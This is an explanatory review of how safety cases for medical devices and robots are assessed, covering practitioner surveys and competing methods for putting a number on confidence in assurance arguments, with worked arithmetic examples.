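A hospital still can't assume that safety cases work. They cost money that could go towards other safety work, such as another usability study, so they should be compared with the best alternative use of that money. Some researchers think detailed standards for each kind of product would be a better use of effort.

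Habli, Alexander and Hawkins want researchers to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test rival explanations, including unfavourable ones. This is more practical than counting accidents. Researchers could record how many design changes result from writing a safety case. There should be few if safety cases mainly produce reassuring documents rather than making engineers examine their assumptions.

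### What practitioners and reviewers report

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 39 practitioners and six academics to take part, and nine agreed. The nine included two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal certifying agency. They each had between six and 25 years' experience of safety-critical systems. Each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview and then completed a survey.

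Seven of the nine said that the structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor explained that the structure made it easier to describe problems to a manufacturer. Three found that writing a safety case made a team think more rigorously. Survey participants rated the importance of each benefit at an average of 3.86 out of 5.

They considered size the biggest difficulty, because large diagrams are hard to navigate and understand. Keeping up with design changes came next, followed by a shortage of people who can write a convincing argument. Some also worried that manufacturers can overlook a danger when they choose their own line of argument. Seven recommended starting early, and seven recommended involving a wider range of people in the analysis, including external reviewers.

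The results are plausible, but Cheng and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and safety conferences, so people with little interest in safety cases probably did not take part. The study also measured what people thought of safety cases, not whether the systems were safer.

Reviewers don't always judge the same argument the same way twice. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments. When the students judged the same conclusion twice with the same support, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories on a five-point scale. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, but the experiment didn't include any.

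### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers hope that calculating confidence can make judgements about safety cases more consistent. Confidence is how strongly somebody believes a claim, so it differs from a failure rate. For example, a reviewer could be 90 per cent confident that a robot drops fewer than 1 patient in 10,000.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show what depends on what. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that a load test was sound. If it was, she is 95 per cent sure that the arms can hold a patient. If it wasn't, she would put the chance at 40 per cent, because the arms might be strong enough anyway. Her overall confidence is:

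0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5 per cent

A large network repeats this calculation many times, and software does the arithmetic.

*Belief functions*, from Dempster–Shafer theory, let the reviewer leave part of her belief undecided. She might assign 70 per cent to "the arms are strong enough" and 10 per cent to "they aren't", and leave 20 per cent undecided. Her belief in the claim is then 70 per cent. Its plausibility is 90 per cent, which is what her belief would become if new evidence resolved all her uncertainty in the claim's favour. Keeping the undecided part separate distinguishes a reviewer who has seen evidence against a claim from one who has seen very little evidence.

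Do Hoang combined the two approaches for MIRAS. She kept undecided belief but set disbelief to zero, arguing that an author includes only evidence that somebody has observed. Ordinary Bayesian network software could then do the calculations. The method suits an author strengthening an argument, but a reviewer cannot use it to record evidence against a claim.

In the simplest case, a single item B supports a claim A:

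g(A) = p × g(B)

Here g is confidence, and p is confidence in the step from B to A. If a reviewer is 80 per cent confident in a test result and 90 per cent confident that the result supports the claim, her confidence in the claim is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

Suppose a second, independent item C could support the claim by itself. If q is confidence in the step from C to A, the formula becomes:

g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C)

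In Do Hoang's example, q and g(C) are both 70 per cent, and confidence in the claim rises from 72 to about 86 per cent.

She then varies one value at a time to see which matters most. If confidence in B falls to zero, confidence in A drops to 49 per cent, and if it rises to 100 per cent, confidence in A reaches about 95 per cent. The same changes to C shift confidence in A only between 72 and about 92 per cent, so better evidence for B would help more. A *tornado graph* shows these ranges as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

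A different formula covers claims that need all their supports, such as the claim that the team has dealt with every hazard. Do Hoang acknowledges that this formula needs improvement. For example, it can give odd results when one support matters much less than another. If the weights are 1 and 0.1, it gives 55 per cent confidence in the claim even when the reviewer is completely confident in both supports.

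### The MIRAS confidence network

Do Hoang converted the whole MIRAS safety argument into a network and calculated confidence in the argument's top claim, that the robot is at least as safe as an ordinary walker. The calculation took a few minutes in AgenaRisk, a commercial program.

Because the final robot didn't exist, she had to choose the starting confidence values. She assigned 99 per cent to contexts, the presence of control systems and evidence that the team had followed a development process, and 80 per cent to test results. The resulting confidence in the top claim was 73.12 per cent.

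Do Hoang calls the figure only a reference value for the sensitivity analysis, so it doesn't mean there was a 73 per cent chance that the walker was as safe as an ordinary one. The two decimal places come from the arithmetic and don't show how much anyone knew about the robot.

The sensitivity analysis ranked the contexts and items of evidence by their effect on the top claim. One context had a particularly large influence because, Do Hoang explains, it was attached directly to the top claim, while other items were several levels down. The ranking therefore partly reflects how she drew the argument. A test of whether the robot drops patients could rank low simply because it sits under several layers of goals.

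The software also used slightly different formulas from hers and couldn't vary confidence in the steps between claims. Varying one value at a time can't show what happens if two are wrong together, as they might be if the same laboratory ran the tests behind both. The analysis could still help a team decide which evidence to examine first, if someone also considers how badly a patient could be hurt.

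### Why the numbers can mislead

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence. The evidence for each method was usually an example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods.

In one type of counterexample, strong evidence hides a serious gap. Suppose a method averages confidence over 20 hazards. The team is 95 per cent confident that it has dealt with each of 19 hazards, but has no confidence that it has dealt with the last, which could be the robot dropping the patient. The average is still about 90 per cent.

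The result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. The average of one claim at 95 per cent and another at 50 per cent is 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

In another example, Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that a hazard list was complete from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 89 to 86 per cent. A team using the method could therefore be almost certain that its hazard list was incomplete and still feel confident about the robot.

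Graydon and Holloway couldn't test the method that Do Hoang had published with her supervisors, because the paper contained no worked example to reproduce. They concluded that all 12 methods need further validation before anyone recommends using them to decide whether a critical system can enter service.

Expert approval doesn't provide that validation. One group of researchers presented their method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway note that people may give the answer they think researchers want, and that the experts had no data on whether the method worked.

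### Replies to the criticism

In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) trace some of the strange results to the Bayesian methods' need for an estimate of how likely a conclusion is when one of its supports is false. People can rarely estimate this probability reliably. In the load test example, this probability is the 40 per cent chance that the arms are strong enough even if the test was unsound.

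Nešić and colleagues instead calculate a lower limit for confidence by leaving out the cases in which a support is false. In the load test example, this limit would be 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. They report that their method behaved as expected on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that a reviewer should reject an argument with an obvious hole before calculating anything. Their method also multiplies confidence in the hazard claims by confidence that the list of hazards is complete. If those are 90 and 85 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent. If confidence that the list is complete drops to 0.01 per cent, the result is 0.009 per cent.

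Bloomfield and Rushby previously recommended multiplying together the confidence in each supporting claim. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the result for a large argument is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure. For example, fifty claims at 99 per cent confidence each would give only about 61 per cent.

They defend using numbers by citing the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently and this contributed to a disastrous decision. But they also cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

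The newer methods avoid some absurd results, but that doesn't show that claims with a calculated confidence of 76.5 per cent are true about three-quarters of the time. To find out, researchers would have to score many safety cases before their systems entered service and then see which claims proved false. Until somebody does this, a safety case's score being above a threshold isn't a good reason for a hospital to accept a robot.

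### Challenging each level of the argument

Hawkins thinks safety cases need a better process, not new notations or software. His 2025 method has six stages. The person writing the safety case develops one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, decides how to answer them, and then does so. After these four stages have been repeated for each level, the safety case goes to independent review, which can also happen along the way. The last stage is monitoring and updating the safety case while the system is in use.

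An author can answer a challenge to a safety case in five ways: rebut it, change the system or argument, give reasons for confidence, show how people will operate the system safely, or arrange monitoring. Hawkins applies this approach to an insulin pump whose hazard log initially lists only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

| Challenge | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The manufactured pump may differ from its design document | Argue that qualified people wrote and checked the document |
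| Somebody may modify the pump | Cite tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Staff may use the pump in an unplanned way | Cite training records and audits from hospitals |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Justify the process behind it and set up reporting of new hazards |
| Experience with pumps shows that materials can cause allergic reactions | Add the hazard to the log and a claim to the argument |

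The author can specify early what training records and audits will need to show. In GSN, the author can show a challenge with a dotted arrow and put a cross through it once the challenge is defeated. Hawkins recommends keeping the record of challenges in a separate view, so later readers can see which doubts the team considered without losing track of the main argument.

The argument for trusting the hazard log is that experienced people followed a rigorous process, but in the allergy example that process missed a hazard. Adding allergic reactions to the log corrects that omission. A reviewer should still ask why the team missed them and what else it could have missed for the same reason.

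Asking authors to challenge their own work may reduce confirmation bias, but they could choose challenges they already know how to answer. Independent review helps prevent this. Hawkins demonstrated the method only on this simplified pump and left tests on more complex systems and by other safety case developers to future work.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, also requires doubting a case before accepting it, but it sets stricter rules for the reasoning. Each claim must follow from the claims beneath it, and a separate "sideclaim" states the conditions that make the step valid. For the robot that holds a patient, the step from "The team has dealt with every listed hazard" to "The robot is acceptably safe" would have the sideclaim "The list is complete".

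Reviewers then look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument. The team must defeat each one or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. They calculate confidence only after the argument meets this standard.

A reviewer separates what a test measured from the claim it is meant to support. For example, "The arms held 14 kilograms in every test" is a measurement that might be offered as evidence for the claim "The arms can hold a patient who faints". To judge how well the measurement supports the claim, the reviewer compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose strong arms pass a test with a hanging weight 99 per cent of the time, and arms too weak for a fainting patient pass it 90 per cent of the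 time. Strong arms are then only 1.1 times as likely to pass as weak ones, so the test hardly distinguishes them. If strong arms also pass a falling-weight test 99 per cent of the time but weak arms pass it only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 9.9 and the test is far more informative.

Assurance 2.0 relies heavily on reviewers noticing problems in the earlier stages. Bloomfield and Rushby assume that reviewers would reject a claim with very little support, but a tired or overconfident reviewer might not. Their report contains no trial in which reviewers using Assurance 2.0 find more faults than reviewers who don't use it. They also acknowledge that few practitioners in existing studies showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods.

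The numbers may be most useful for showing what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby add together the risk if it is right and the risk if it is wrong, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a robot would drop 1 patient in 100,000 if its safety argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong, and the reviewer is 95 per cent confident that it is right:

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/17,000

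The overall risk is nearly six times the figure in the safety case, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong. Halving the risk stated in the safety case would reduce the overall risk only to about 1 in 18,000, while using better evidence to halve the doubt about the argument would reduce it to about 1 in 29,000. The team would do better to spend its remaining money on the falling-weight test than on a slightly more reliable motor.
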